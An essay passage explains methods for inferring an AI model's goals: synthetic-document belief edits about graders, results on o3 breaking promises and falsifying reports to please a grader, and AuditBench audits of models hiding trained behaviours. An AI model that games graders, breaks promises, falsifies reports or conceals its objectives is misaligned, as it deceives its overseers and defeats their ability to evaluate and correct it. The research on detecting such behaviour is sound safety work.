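*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* distinguishes two kinds of learning in a hypothetical brain-like AI, one that updates beliefs and one that changes desires. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact without changing what she wants, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it acquires a new desire. If an AI learns in these two ways, reading a thousand pages about Alice's love of pears could improve its predictions without making it want to bring her one. Current language models don't separate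 the two so cleanly, but training on facts and training on rewards can still affect them differently.

Asking a system what Alice wants therefore tests only its knowledge. The answer is still useful alongside the pear test, because if the robot says "a pear" and brings an apple, the tester can rule out ignorance. But bad behaviour isn't enough to identify the motive. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that a system that games its reward may be seeking reward, seeking the appearance of success, following a mixture of other motives, or scheming.

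### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to run something like Alice's tests without showing the model a suspicious situation. They change the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another, while a second copy learns the reverse. Neither set of documents describes how AI models behave. The researchers then give both copies ordinary tasks and compare the results.

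In the fruit example, one copy would learn that the grader prefers apples and Alice prefers pears, and the other would learn the opposite. The measure is how often the first copy brings apples minus how often the second does. If every system does what its goal requires 90% of the time, the results would be as follows.

| What the system has learned | Apples from first copy | Apples from second copy | Difference |
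|---|---|---|---|
| To please the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| To give Alice what she wants | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| To deliver apples | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Changing only the belief about the grader would work less well, because a system that served Alice might reasonably infer that she liked whatever the grader rewarded.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version rather than to the method. Still, the error that would matter most to Alice is mistaking a model that serves its users for one that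 serves its grader.

They then tested o3 at four stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Over the run, the model's coding style increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences. Its choices in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed little, so it hadn't just become more sensitive to authority in general.

In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

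| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty. Someone who saw only those runs might have concluded that the model was honest. A second test gave the model a reason to falsify reports, and the gap was again much larger late in training.

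These are unreleased stages of one model, and further training may have changed the behaviour. The trend might also arise because later models learn the documents better, but the researchers examined this and other explanations and found none that accounted for it. Training models to cheat on tests had a similar effect. On one feature of coding style, it raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

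### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

These tests start from a suspicion about what the system might be pursuing, which an auditor often doesn't have. According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks and colleagues (2025) used invented documents to teach a model what gets high scores from reward models, the systems that score outputs during training, and the model then generalised to behave accordingly. An auditor who didn't know about the documents would have to discover that objective from the model itself.

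In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated auditor can do this kind of work. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

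| Tools available to the auditor | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many replies that the auditor begins and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus adjusting the model's internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |

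In the middle three rows, a second AI wrote a varied set of prompts for the auditor. Without those prompts, the three techniques did no better than conversation. The techniques can work because a model that has learned to hide something when it speaks as the assistant may reveal it in another role.

Of these behaviours, deferring to users is the closest to seeking Alice's approval. Auditors using conversation alone found it in only 17 of 64 audits. With summaries of longer scripted conversations, they found it in 41, but their detections of another behaviour, concern for animal welfare, fell from 60 to 37. So an auditor who relied on one tool could easily miss a behaviour that another tool would have revealed.

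Success also depended on how the researchers had created the hidden behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. The tools helped much less when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour, which is how Alice's robot would learn. The success rate could be even lower for goals that arise by accident, since every model in the benchmark had one definite behaviour to find.

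Reading a model's internal states may eventually provide evidence that its behaviour can't. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. But awareness of a grader doesn't show what a model's goal is, since a model that serves its users could be aware of one too.

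Whatever method a tester uses, developers should keep some tests out of training. If they penalise the robot for bringing the wax apple, it may learn to care what Alice wants, or it may learn that people check for wax. Either way, it would pass that test the next time, so the tester would need a new one, perhaps using a real apple that has gone brown inside.
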